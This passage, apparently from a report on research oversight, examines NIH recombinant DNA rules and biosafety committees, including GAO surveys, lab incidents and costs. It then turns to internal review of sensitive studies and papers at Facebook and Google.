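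Review may be faster for a team that later proposes an equivalent experiment. If NIH's Office of Science Policy rules that there is no substantive difference between the two experiments, the team can skip the director's review and the public comment period, but it still needs the local committee's approval.

### What sorting saves

Sorting experiments can reduce both kinds of error that reviewers make. In the earlier example, a lab had 1,000 proposals a year, 20 of them harmful, and a single reviewer who read them all stopped 98 harmless projects and passed four harmful ones.

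Now suppose the lab exempts 840 of the proposals, and all 20 harmful ones are among the remaining 160. Three equally skilled reviewers read each of the 160 and decide by majority. If they make their mistakes independently, they stop about four harmless projects and pass about two harmful ones. The review takes 480 readings, less than half as many as before.

This works only if the exempt list is accurate. If it wrongly included three of the 20 harmful projects, nobody would read them, and the lab would pass about five harmful projects in total. That is worse than having one reviewer read everything. A lab that sorts its work this way should therefore spend some of the time it saves on checking the list.

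### Who sits on the committee

A biosafety committee must have at least five members who together can judge the safety of the research. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and must represent the health and environmental interests of the surrounding community. NIH suggests public health officials, for example. It also recommends including someone from the technical staff, who may know better than the professors what happens in the lab.

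NIH wanted outsiders on the committees partly to involve the public. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987), a report on these committees by the investigative arm of Congress, quotes the NIH director's 1976 statement that a committee needed enough expertise and diversity "to ensure respect for its advice and counsel". Outsiders might also ask questions that would not occur to the scientists. But they are of limited use if they know too little to challenge an expert, and the guidelines require two of them without saying how to choose them.

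Committee members may not review a project they work on, expect to work on or have a direct financial interest in, except to answer the committee's questions. This rule covers the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it does not stop a scientist from judging the work of a friend, a rival or the head of her own department.

An institution must appoint a biological safety officer if it works at biosafety level 3 or 4, grows more than 10 litres of modified culture, or studies gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a population. The officer sits on the committee, inspects laboratories periodically, investigates accidents, and reports serious problems to the committee and the institution. Hendrik Schön's reviewers at Bell Labs had nobody to do such checks. But the officer is usually an employee, and the rules for the post don't protect the officer from dismissal.

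Outsiders can now see more of what the committees do. Under NIH's earlier rules, institutions had to release minutes only if someone requested them. According to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), institutions must now post the approved minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025, with permitted redactions, and NIH publishes the members' names. The redactions may hide some details of what a committee approved.

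### What the lead researcher decides

Much of the system still depends on the lead researcher, whom the guidelines call the principal investigator. She makes the first assessment of the risk, proposes the containment level, and decides whether her experiment needs only notice. She must submit the plan and any later changes to the committee, train her staff, and correct mistakes that could release modified organisms. She must also report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses within 30 days. Some exposures to dangerous microbes must be reported to NIH immediately.

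Because the lists are published, a researcher can tell that an experiment needs approval even if she doesn't sense that it is dangerous. A colleague can check the same lists and correct her if she is wrong. But exempt work requires no registration, so the committee may never hear of an experiment that she has wrongly treated as exempt.

Anyone can report a violation to NIH and the institution. NIH can then suspend or end funding for the project and for the institution's other recombinant DNA research, or require NIH approval in advance for all such projects there. A university therefore has a financial reason to monitor every laboratory. One passage in the guidelines could confuse a careful researcher because it lists the notice tier among the work that may not start without the committee's approval, which contradicts their description of that tier.

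### How companies came in

The guidelines apply to any institution that receives NIH support for recombinant DNA research, and they cover all such research there, whoever pays for it. A company without NIH money usually does not have to follow them. NIH encourages these companies to comply voluntarily and has changed some of the rules to make that easier.

Companies mainly worry about trade secrets. NIH lets a company mark which parts of its submission are confidential, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. If a company marks a request for an exemption or approval as proprietary, NIH consults the company before issuing a public notice. This lets the company get a ruling on its experiment without telling competitors how the experiment works. The public learns less as a result, though the risk may be the same as from a university laboratory.

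NIH also relaxed the conflict-of-interest rule for companies that comply voluntarily. Their employees may vote on a project in which they have a direct financial interest, as long as they do not work on it. In a small company where everyone owns shares, the usual rule might leave almost nobody able to vote. But on a committee of five that decides by majority, three employees who own shares could outvote the two outsiders, who must still follow the usual rule.

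Some local governments made compliance with the NIH guidelines compulsory. In 1976 Harvard University's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory alarmed people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council asked for a pause and appointed a board of residents to study the question. In 1977 the council passed an ordinance that applied the guidelines, with some additions, to everyone in the city, including private companies. Other towns later adopted their own rules. The ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away, since the biotechnology company Biogen opened laboratories in Cambridge a few years later.

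Compliance elsewhere remained uneven. In 1987, GAO estimated that only about half of the companies doing this research had registered a committee with NIH. A company might comply to reassure its neighbours, or because it expected Congress to pass a stricter law if too few did.

### How the rules were relaxed

The scientists at Asilomar had to guess at most of the risks. NIH researchers later tested one of the original fears by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli*. They reported in 1979 that mice did not become infected when fed or injected with the bacteria. As laboratories gained experience without any known outbreak, NIH lowered containment requirements and exempted more types of experiment. This safety record was weaker evidence than the mouse experiment, because laboratories had built it while following the rules.

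GAO reported that by 1987, about 16% of the research originally covered by the guidelines still needed committee approval before it could start. This figure appeared in a footnote that did not explain how GAO had measured the research, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. GAO also reported that many scientists saw little reason to single out recombinant DNA when hazardous chemicals and ordinary infectious microbes seemed riskier.

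Experience has since allowed NIH to treat the two types of experiment paused in 1974 quite differently. Researchers still need the NIH director's approval to give a microbe drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if that resistance could make a disease harder to control. But those who work in cell cultures with no more than two thirds of an animal virus's genome may only need to give notice, as long as nothing in the cells can supply what the virus is missing.

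Researchers can ask NIH for new exemptions, and the director can add a class of experiments to the list after public notice and comment. Local committees can demand extra precautions, but in most cases they need NIH's permission to lower a containment level. This makes some sense, because a committee that is too strict mainly delays its own researchers, while one that is too lenient may endanger people outside the institution.

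In 2019 NIH also ended the national panel's case-by-case review of gene transfer into people. It argued that other bodies already oversaw this work and that no other area of clinical research had to report to both NIH and the Food and Drug Administration. Local committees still had to approve the research.

Some rules have become stricter. Gene drive experiments now require at least biosafety level 2 because their effects outside the laboratory are uncertain. According to NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the government went beyond review in July 2026 and banned federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make microbes more harmful.

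### The draft policy of 2026

NIH now proposes to replace the guidelines. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would no longer cover genetically modified plants, but it would cover research with unmodified disease-causing microbes as well as genetically modified ones. Covering unmodified microbes would address the complaint GAO heard almost 40 years earlier, that the rules left out dangerous microbes whose DNA nobody had altered.

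The draft would also let one member or a small group approve lower-risk work on behalf of the whole committee. The current rules do not allow this, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). Reviewers could still send difficult cases to the full committee, which would be told about every approval.

NIH says that it wants to remove red tape for low-risk research, but its draft could add red tape for some of that research. The researcher who creates modified mice can now start as soon as he gives notice, but under the draft he would have to wait for at least one committee member's approval. The student with the glowing bacteria might have to wait too, because the draft lists modified versions of even the safest group of microbes for this kind of review. The draft applies only to research with a "known or potential risk to human health", so she would avoid the review only if her experiment had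 no such risk.

NIH took comments until 19 October 2026 and planned to publish the final policy that fall (NIH, 2026). The draft would take effect six months after publication, so the current tiers should apply until at least spring 2027.

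## Biosafety committees: how well they have worked

NIH can tell a university which experiments its biosafety committee must approve, but the rules work only if the committee meets and researchers bring it their plans. Often the committee did not meet or researchers did not bring it their plans. In a 1987 survey, a quarter of the committees at universities and similar institutions had not held a full meeting on recombinant DNA for two years, and later inquiries found committees that barely existed. Yet nobody has confirmed an outbreak caused by the experiments they oversee. The committees may have done better than their records suggest, or most of the work may never have been very dangerous.

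### The 1987 survey

In May 1987 GAO sent questionnaires to the chairs of all 312 committees registered with NIH and promised them confidentiality. Of the 261 who replied, 56 worked at companies. The other 205 worked in what GAO called the public sector, meaning universities and other institutions that had to follow the guidelines. The answers fill most of GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), and companies came out ahead on nearly everything except openness:

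| Chairs' answers | Public sector | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee has adopted emergency plans for laboratory accidents | 41% | 73% |
| Institution monitors the health of staff who work with recombinant DNA | 30% | 66% |
| Containment rules are stricter than NIH's | 20% | 50% |
| Committee used laboratory inspections in the past two years | 61% | 82% |
| Committee announces its meetings to the public | 9% | 0% |
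| No full meeting on recombinant DNA in the past two years | 25% | 9% |

The comparison makes companies look better than they were, because it leaves out the roughly half that had not registered a committee. A company that registers voluntarily probably cares more about safety, or about its reputation, than one that doesn't. Companies also had more need of some precautions, because more than half of them grew modified organisms in batches of over 10 litres, compared with 13% of public institutions. The committees may have had little to do with the health monitoring, since about four in five of the companies' programmes also covered staff who did other work. At many universities, the safety office or the lead researcher wrote the emergency plans, so a laboratory could have a plan even if the committee had not adopted one.

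The figure for meetings also needs some care, because about one in eight public-sector committees had received no proposals in the past year and some committees voted by post or telephone. But 44% of the public-sector chairs who answered the question said they at least sometimes decided alone on non-exempt research, compared with 33% at companies.

More than 90% of committee chairs in both companies and the public sector said they rarely or never denied approval, and most committees usually approved proposals without changes. This could mean that researchers proposed sensible precautions because they knew someone would check, or that the committees approved proposals without much scrutiny. Among company committees, 36% had required stricter containment than the guidelines did for at least some proposals, compared with 19% of public-sector committees.

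About three quarters of the chairs told GAO that they would have kept their members from outside the institution even if NIH had stopped requiring them. Among company chairs, 63% said outsiders sometimes raised scientific issues that the other members would have missed. Only 42% of public-sector chairs agreed, and 44% said their outsiders had contributed very little. Many of these outsiders were genetic engineers, although the chairs rated that background as the least valuable. The chairs most wanted an outsider from public health, but only about a quarter of the committees had one.

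### Experiments the committees never saw

Committees can only review experiments they know about, so GAO asked chairs how likely it was that people at their institution were doing non-exempt recombinant DNA research without the committee's knowledge. In the public sector, 35% of chairs thought this at least somewhat likely, compared with 26% at companies.

These figures count chairs, not experiments. They show that many of the people running the system did not trust it to find everything, but not that a third of the work escaped review or that any of the missing work was dangerous. They may not even identify the worst committees, because a vigilant chair who knows how researchers behave may worry more than a complacent one.

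GAO's only check on the chairs' knowledge was an earlier study that had identified 25 universities where, in 1984, at least one researcher was thinking of releasing genetically engineered organisms outdoors within one to five years. In 1987 the chairs at 16 of these universities said they had reviewed no such proposal and did not expect one in the next two years. Some of the researchers had presumably dropped or postponed their plans, so the comparison can't show how many of the 16 chairs were wrong. A better test would be to sample published papers from each university and look for the matching approvals.

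### The elm trees at Montana State

At least one committee chair, at Montana State University, was wrong when he told GAO in the survey that he expected no outdoor releases. In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a professor there, was preparing to inject engineered bacteria into 14 elm trees on campus to see whether they would fight Dutch elm disease. EPA told him he needed its approval first. He applied on 15 June and injected the trees on 18 June without waiting for an answer.

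Strobel wrote to the biosafety committee on 13 July, asking it to review the experiment he had already started. The committee held an emergency meeting in August and a hearing later that month. By then it had emerged that he had done similar experiments in four states, some as early as 1983. He destroyed the trees on 1 September, and the university's president reprimanded him the next day.

Newspapers quoted Strobel as calling the release "civil disobedience", because he did not want a review to disrupt his field-testing schedule. He later said he had been wrong and had spoken in anger. He also said he had not known the regulations well, but the committee concluded that ignorance did not explain the release.

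The university had made this easy for Strobel. It had done recombinant DNA research for several years before it officially set up a biosafety committee in December 1986. The chair then wrote to every department to ask who was doing such work, but Strobel did not reply, and the committee had no other way to find out.

The NIH guidelines probably did not apply after all. The committee thought the bacteria contained no recombinant DNA, although they still counted as a genetically engineered pesticide under EPA's rules. The case was therefore mainly a breach of EPA's rules, which makes it weaker evidence against the NIH system than it first appears. It is better evidence about penalties, since EPA required Strobel to get the committee's review and a co-sponsor for any future application, and an EPA official admitted that this penalty was mild. The committee's chair agreed that the risk had been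 low but was disappointed. He feared that if researchers could skip review whenever the risk was low, each of them would decide which experiments needed it.

Fourteen years later, committees still had trouble learning what researchers were doing. Louis Kirchhoff, a professor of medicine at the University of Iowa, told a conference summarised in NIH's *IBCs in a Changing Research Landscape* that researchers complied better with the rules for radioactive materials and animal experiments than with those for DNA work. They could not obtain isotopes or animals without disclosing their plans, but they could work with DNA without asking anyone for supplies. A frontier AI lab has a similar checkpoint if its researchers must apply for computing power, at least for experiments too big to run on a spare machine.

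### Committees that existed on paper

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a bioweapons watchdog group, asked 390 biosafety committees for the minutes they had to release on request. According to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), many universities declined, and some did not seem to have an active committee. Hammond recalled that Utah State University, a centre of research on potential biological weapons, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

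The Sunshine Project's survey covered 439 committees, and fewer than 5% met the project's own standard for an "adequate" level of public oversight, according to the UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. The committees and NIH replied that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines, according to GMWatch's *breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), an article on a campaign group's website. NIH had been getting questions about access to minutes, and in May 2004 Patterson sent the committees a memo on the subject, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*.

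Surveys of hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010 are stronger evidence of safety problems than an activist's unanswered letters, since a committee might be rude to an activist and still review experiments carefully. Undark reports that many of the committees that replied did not train their members, and that many approved research without the full committee, both of which broke NIH's rules. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for ensuring that the relevant experiments reached the committee.

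NIH did sometimes act. Around 2007 it decided that Virginia Tech's committee was not working properly and made the members review all the relevant research on campus again. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who had recently joined the committee and later chaired it, said researchers had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". He began sending each proposal, typically 50 to 100 pages long, to members who knew the subject, or to someone at another university if nobody did. He was seeking tenure at the time, which required the approval of senior colleagues, and he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their plans weren't good enough. People at the 2001 conference had worried about this situation. Adelman still thought a committee could work well if it had a committed chair and strong support from the university.

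NIH had no routine way of finding other cases like Virginia Tech's. It once announced a year of site visits in its *rDNA Compliance Reminder*, but Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark that it did not audit committees because "that isn't really our role as a funder". Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has served on the Rutgers committee for 20 years, thinks weak oversight naturally results from letting institutions judge their own research. He wants an independent agency to enforce binding rules. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, told Undark that weak programmes were rare in her experience because institutions know how much trouble a weak programme can cause. But her clients are presumably institutions that care enough about biosafety to hire a consultant, so her experience may not be typical.

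Undark's reporter watched three committees in New York, and their reviews sound quite serious. At Columbia University, an outside member asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses could keep them from mixing. But only four of the eight institutions that Undark approached let the reporter in, and the committees that agree to be observed are probably among the better ones.

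### Unreported infections at Texas A&M

The Sunshine Project's best-known discovery concerned accidents at Texas A&M University. In February 2006 a researcher there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after an exposure in a high-containment laboratory. In April, three more were exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever, though none became ill. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the university knew about the brucellosis case but did not tell the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It did not report the Q fever exposures either.

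Texas A&M reported the brucellosis case in April 2007, a year after doctors confirmed it, according to CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*. By then the Sunshine Project was asking for the university's records as part of a review of laboratories competing to host a new federal biodefence centre. That summer CDC stopped the university's work on "select agents", the dangerous microbes and toxins on a government list.

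The penalty was much harsher than Strobel's. In early 2008 the university's new president offered to pay $1 million so that the research could restart sooner, according to CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*. The university had first proposed $10,000. The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus* reports that most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000. The university was evidently more worried about losing months of research than about paying the usual fine.

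The Texas A&M case shows why counts of reported accidents are unreliable. Around that time, The News, a Texas newspaper, reported that CDC had learned of 15 exposures to select agents since 2006 at the 350 facilities authorised to use them. That count would have left out the Texas A&M cases if an activist had not requested the records. The case doesn't show that the university's biosafety committee had approved anything it should have stopped, because the duty Texas A&M broke came from the select agent rules, not from NIH's guidelines.

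### Public minutes and NIH's draft policy

The 2025 rule requiring institutions to post their committees' minutes should fix much of what Hammond encountered. When Undark asked the eight New York institutions for minutes in 2021, none supplied a copy for nearly two months. Now anyone can look for the minutes online, and a committee that hasn't met for years will have none to post.

Posting minutes also has risks. Biosafety officers told Undark that researchers fear harassment, and that details such as a laboratory's location could help a thief. Institutions can redact such details, and Boston University was already posting all of its committee's minutes voluntarily. More seriously, minutes cover only experiments that reached the committee, so Strobel's experiment on elm trees would have appeared in Montana State's minutes two months late.

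NIH's draft policy of August 2026 would go further on accidents. Institutions would have to tell NIH within 24 hours about any possible laboratory infection, any release that might endanger the community, and any incident in the two highest containment levels. They would also have to report research done without the required approval. Institutions would handle minor incidents internally, such as a bite from a mouse in a basic laboratory, but they would have to post those reports online along with the ones they send to NIH.

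The draft is more lenient about near misses. An institution could report them confidentially to a new national data centre, and NIH would not use the information to punish anyone unless the incident had caused an infection or a release. This seems sensible, because people have little reason to voluntarily report an embarrassing incident to the agency that funds their research.

The draft would also replace the yearly registration of committees with a written assurance that the institution complies. NIH would have to approve the assurance before research could go ahead, and would renew it at least every four years. Project approvals would expire after three years. However, the draft's list of NIH's duties does not include routine audits. NIH would check documents, respond to reported incidents and publish an annual summary of them, so it would still depend on institutions to report their own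 failures.

Biosafety professionals had asked for some of this. In March 2026, their main professional association, ABSA International (2026), told NIH that it supported lighter review for low-risk work, broader coverage of dangerous microbes and more authority for the committees. It also wanted one framework for all laboratories, whoever funds their research, which NIH's draft does not provide. One member who answered the association's survey noticed that biosafety staff in NIH's consultation mostly spoke for themselves and hardly anyone spoke for an institution. The member took this as a sign of how little institutional leaders were involved.

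As of early December 2026, NIH had apparently not published a final version, so the old guidelines and the 2025 rule on minutes remained in force.

### What the rules cost researchers

The best-known figures on cost come from Dias and colleagues' 2010 study of anthrax and Ebola research. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, Congress passed two laws that tightened control of select agents. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* explains that the resulting rules govern who may possess, use and transfer these agents. Staff need background checks, and laboratories must meet detailed specifications. These legal requirements apply in addition to anything a biosafety committee requires.

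Dias and colleagues counted the papers published for each million dollars of research funding before and after 2002. For comparison they included *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover. *Pathogen Security* gives their results, from which the rise in the cost of each paper follows:

| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
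| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The study reports a two- to fivefold increase in the cost per paper. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, which the select agent rules can't have caused. If the same causes affected anthrax and Ebola papers equally, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

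Even these smaller figures probably exaggerate the effect of the rules. The government was rapidly increasing biodefence funding, which buys buildings and equipment years before it produces papers. The study also did not allow for changes in the kind of research, and its authors acknowledged that their data were soft. The rules may well have made each paper more expensive, but they did not drive researchers away. More papers appeared each year, and more organisations took part.

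None of this measures the burden of biosafety committees, which require much less of researchers. The evidence on that burden is thinner and suggests it is smaller. In GAO's survey, 87% of public-sector chairs and 82% of company chairs thought their members spent about the right amount of time on reviews. About 95% reported no protests in two years from researchers about how the guidelines classified their work. But chairs are not the people waiting for approval, and the protest figure doesn't count researchers who avoid a topic because of the paperwork.

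Caruso, Myatt and Bierer (2020) wrote in *Innovation in biosafety oversight* that having several committees review the same project could add expense and delay without evidence of more safety, and described an agreement that lets one institution's committee decide for all the institutions involved. In Boston, a city committee must also approve all research at the two highest containment levels. A Boston University official told Undark that this sometimes frustrated scientists and did not necessarily make anyone safer. The city's health commission replied that its inspections provided assurance that federal oversight alone could not.

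Companies can also pay an outside firm to run their biosafety committee. By 2022 three firms ran more than 1,000 of these committees, mostly for biotechnology companies and clinics testing gene therapies and vaccines. One firm charged about $6,000 a year, and another, Advarra, aimed to review proposals within six working days. A firm that often refused proposals might lose customers. Advarra responded that its pay did not depend on the decision and that rubber-stamping would ruin its reputation.

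### Few known harms

Defenders of the committees can point to decades of genetic engineering without a confirmed disaster. NIH's summary of the 2001 conference gave part of the credit to scientists who had followed the guidelines. GAO called the safety record exemplary but said it did not necessarily reflect how well the committees had done their job, since many scientists thought the work posed little risk anyway.

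Montana State did recombinant DNA research for years without a committee, and a quarter of the public-sector committees in 1987 had not met for two years, yet no known outbreak followed. This is rough evidence that review was not the only thing preventing serious accidents. The simplest explanation is that most of this work carried little risk, though careful researchers and good laboratory habits may also have made up for the lack of review.

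*The Biosafety Research Road Map* points out that few countries require laboratories to report infections among their staff, so some infections may not be publicly known. The origins of some larger outbreaks are also disputed. Many scientists think an accident at a Soviet laboratory may have started the influenza pandemic of 1977. Scientists and US intelligence agencies have also said that the virus behind Covid-19 could have escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Grant proposals to NIH mentioned a biosafety committee at Wuhan, but Undark could not establish what it did or whether it ever met.

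A clean record is also weaker evidence about rare disasters than about common accidents. If laboratories run n similar experiments without an outbreak, the risk of an outbreak in each experiment could still be as high as about 3/n, because even at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. After 30,000 experiments without an outbreak, the risk could therefore still be 1 in 10,000 per experiment. That would be acceptable if the worst outcome were a sick technician, but not if it were a pandemic. The calculation applies only to experiments of the same kind, so thousands of safe experiments with weakened *E. coli* provide almost no evidence about the risk of working with a modified influenza virus.

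The record therefore supports relaxing the rules for routine work much more strongly than for work on dangerous microbes. At the 2001 conference, Kirchhoff wanted NIH to exempt more experiments so that committees could concentrate on gene transfer into people and on genetically modified animals and plants. The government has since become stricter about the most dangerous work, but its rules have not always been clear. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording of that summer's policy would leave scientists unsure which studies the government would fund.

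## Facebook, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI: review of sensitive studies and papers

NIH can make universities review dangerous experiments because it pays for their research. Software companies fund their own research, so each has mostly decided for itself what to review and why. Facebook set up a committee after an experiment on its users caused an outcry. Google sent papers on awkward subjects to its lawyers and publicists, and its DeepMind laboratory later held papers back to keep them from competitors. Staff at OpenAI complained that they could not publish freely about AI's effects on the economy. Only Microsoft delayed a paper plainly for safety reasons, after its researchers found a gap in the screening of DNA orders.

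### An experiment on 689,003 Facebook users

Facebook uses a ranking program to pick what appears in each user's News Feed, because there are more posts from friends than the user can read. For one week in January 2012, researchers altered the ranking to see whether moods spread between users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results for 689,003 people who used the site in English. Kramer worked at Facebook, while Hancock and his graduate student Guillory were at Cornell University.

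Software sorted posts by looking for positive and negative words. Some users then saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and others saw fewer negative ones. Depending on the user, each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of disappearing from the feed at any one viewing, although it stayed on the friend's own page. Control groups lost a matching share of posts at random. The researchers measured how the users' own choice of words changed compared with these controls:

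| Posts removed from the feed | Change in share of positive words | Change in share of negative words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

These changes are tiny. The roughly 620,000 users who posted that week wrote about 200 words each, so the largest effect comes to about one fewer positive word for every five people. But the researchers can't easily use this as a defence, because they also argued that the result mattered. They wrote that at Facebook's scale, even their smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. A small average can also hide a few people who reacted badly, and the researchers mention no attempt to exclude teenagers or people with depression.

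### Consent and the missing ethics review

Kramer and colleagues treated users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy, which everyone agrees to when opening an account, as informed consent, and did not ask them separately. In July 2014 Verma, the editor-in-chief of the journal that had published the paper, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out, but he did not retract the paper. As a private company, Facebook had no duty to follow the federal rules on human research.

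Cornell's ethics board did not review the experiment either. It decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes, although both Cornell authors had helped to design it. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, had also been worried about the ethics. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* quotes an email in which she recalled the authors indicating that their university's board "had approved the study", when the board had only decided that it had no say.

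Scholars disagreed about how bad this was. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* holds that the users were manipulated and harmed, but it also cites a defender, Meyer, who wanted scientists to run more such studies. Facebook's explanation gives the defenders some support. Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, wrote in *Research at Facebook* that studies in 2011 had suggested that friends' happy posts made people feel bad, and the company wanted to check. If those studies were right, the ordinary News Feed was already making people unhappy, and Facebook had good reason to find out. Refusing the experiment outright would have left the question open, so a reviewer would have done better to ask for volunteers or for a study of existing data. Schroepfer conceded that Facebook should have considered non-experimental methods and put the study before "a wider and more senior group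 of people".

### Facebook's review committee

In October 2014 Schroepfer announced new rules for all research at Facebook, whether or not it was intended for publication. A panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff would review any work on particular groups of people or on deeply personal matters such as emotions, and any collaboration with academics, before it began.

Two years later Jackman (2016), who managed the company's public policy research, described the system in *Research review at Facebook*. An employee first proposes a project to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead can quickly approve routine product tests, such as a change to the size or colour of a button. Proposals about particular groups or very personal topics go to five experts, and the lead can send them anything else that seems doubtful. The five look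 at the likely benefits, the privacy risks and the effect on vulnerable people, often with advice from outside the company. Research begins only when all five agree.

Facebook's review is tiered, but no study is exempt. A biologist who works with a standard strain of *E. coli* can start without telling anyone, while at Facebook a lead sees even the button test. This is probably a small burden if the lead takes five minutes over it. The weak point is the lead's judgement about which tests are routine. Kramer and colleagues presented their experiment as one of the tests Facebook continually ran on its ranking program, this time to see whether emotional posts were more engaging. A busy lead who read that description might have approved it in five minutes too. The 2014 rules explicitly mention emotions, which makes this mistake less likely.

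Requiring all five experts to agree is very strict. If each independently approved 90% of harmless proposals, as in the earlier hypothetical lab, the group would stop 41% of them. Real committees talk to each other and ask for changes, so the true figure is presumably much lower. But Jackman did not say how many proposals the group had received, changed or refused. A comment published by the Petrie-Flom Center (2014), a health law centre at Harvard, welcomed the first announcement but called the promised review impossible to assess from outside, and the fuller account of 2016 did not solve this problem.

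All five members of Facebook's review board were employees. According to MIT Technology Review, the education researcher Rey Junco objected at a meeting in Washington, saying, "You need someone on that review board who can't get fired." Wilhelm Hueper's dismissal from DuPont supports Junco's view. NIH's requirement of two outside members would have been an obvious model, and Facebook had already borrowed other features from university ethics boards.

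Facebook reviewed research to protect both its users and its reputation. The questions about vulnerable people and privacy addressed harm to users, but the company started the review because of bad publicity, and according to MIT Technology Review one of the fields represented on the committee was communications. The extra check on academic partnerships also makes more sense as protection against embarrassment, since a professor's involvement doesn't make an experiment riskier for users. A researcher could test whether an objection was about users by asking whether the committee would still object if nobody outside Facebook ever heard of the study.

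### Google's list of sensitive topics

In 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its existing checks of scientists' papers for trade secrets and similar problems. Three employees said the new review had started in June. Business Recorder's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), a Reuters investigation, describes internal web pages where Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up certain subjects. These included face analysis, sorting people by race, gender or politics, and dozens of others, such as China, Israel, the oil industry, insurance, religion, self-driving vehicles and any study of bias in Google's own services.

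NIH's lists classify experiments by what could go wrong, whereas Google's list classified papers mostly by whom they might annoy. A study of insurance isn't dangerous merely because of its subject, and an experiment that could do damage might involve none of the listed subjects. Google was fairly open about the purpose on one internal page, which warned that seemingly harmless projects could "raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Some of the topics, such as location data, did involve possible harm to the public, but even there, asking publicists for advice suggests that Google was also worried about itself.

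Reuters found at least three papers that reviewers had asked the authors to soften. For one, on systems that recommend videos and articles, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The authors removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube. In their draft, they had raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation and unfair results. In the published version, they wrote that the systems could promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". In a second paper, on understanding foreign languages, the authors toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.

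The third paper, which was closer to a real safety question, showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A safety reviewer might have asked whether to tell the people whose data leaked, or whether anyone could use the same technique on a product already in use. The review took more than 100 emails, but the changes that became public were about wording and legal exposure. In February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, listed them in a message to hundreds of colleagues, which Reuters quoted in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. Lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also removed references to Google technology and the finding about copyrighted content. Carlini called the edits "deeply insidious".

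Google replied that it had no problem with the subject, but that the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately. This is a fair reason for some of the edits. Computer scientists are not the best people to say that their employer has broken European privacy law, and an opposing lawyer could quote them in court. But "concerns" is not a legal term, and replacing it with "considerations" did not correct an error. Authors can learn a lot about a reviewer's motive from such edits. A reviewer worried about misuse will want to remove instructions, but will usually leave in the word "danger".

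### Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she and several colleagues, with outside co-authors including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about large language models, which Google used in its search engine. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises the draft. *Stochastic Parrots* made four criticisms, none of which would have helped anyone to cause harm. It warned that training such models used a great deal of energy, that the data sets were too big for anyone to check for racist and sexist material, and that fluent text could easily fool people. It also argued that the money spent on these models was drawing researchers away from other approaches.

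Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both sides' emails in full. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told staff that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although the rules required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. He said a team then reviewed the paper and found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research, including work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. According to Dean, Gebru then said she would leave unless she was told whom he and another manager had consulted and what each person had said. Google accepted her resignation.

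Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. For two months she heard nothing from those staff except requests for updates. Then she was called to a meeting at a few hours' notice, where her manager's manager told her that "it has been decided" that she must retract the paper by 27 November. She asked who had objected and what she could change. Eventually her manager was allowed to read her a confidential document, but not to tell her who had written it. She wrote a detailed response, which she said was ignored. She said Google fired her when she had only asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday.

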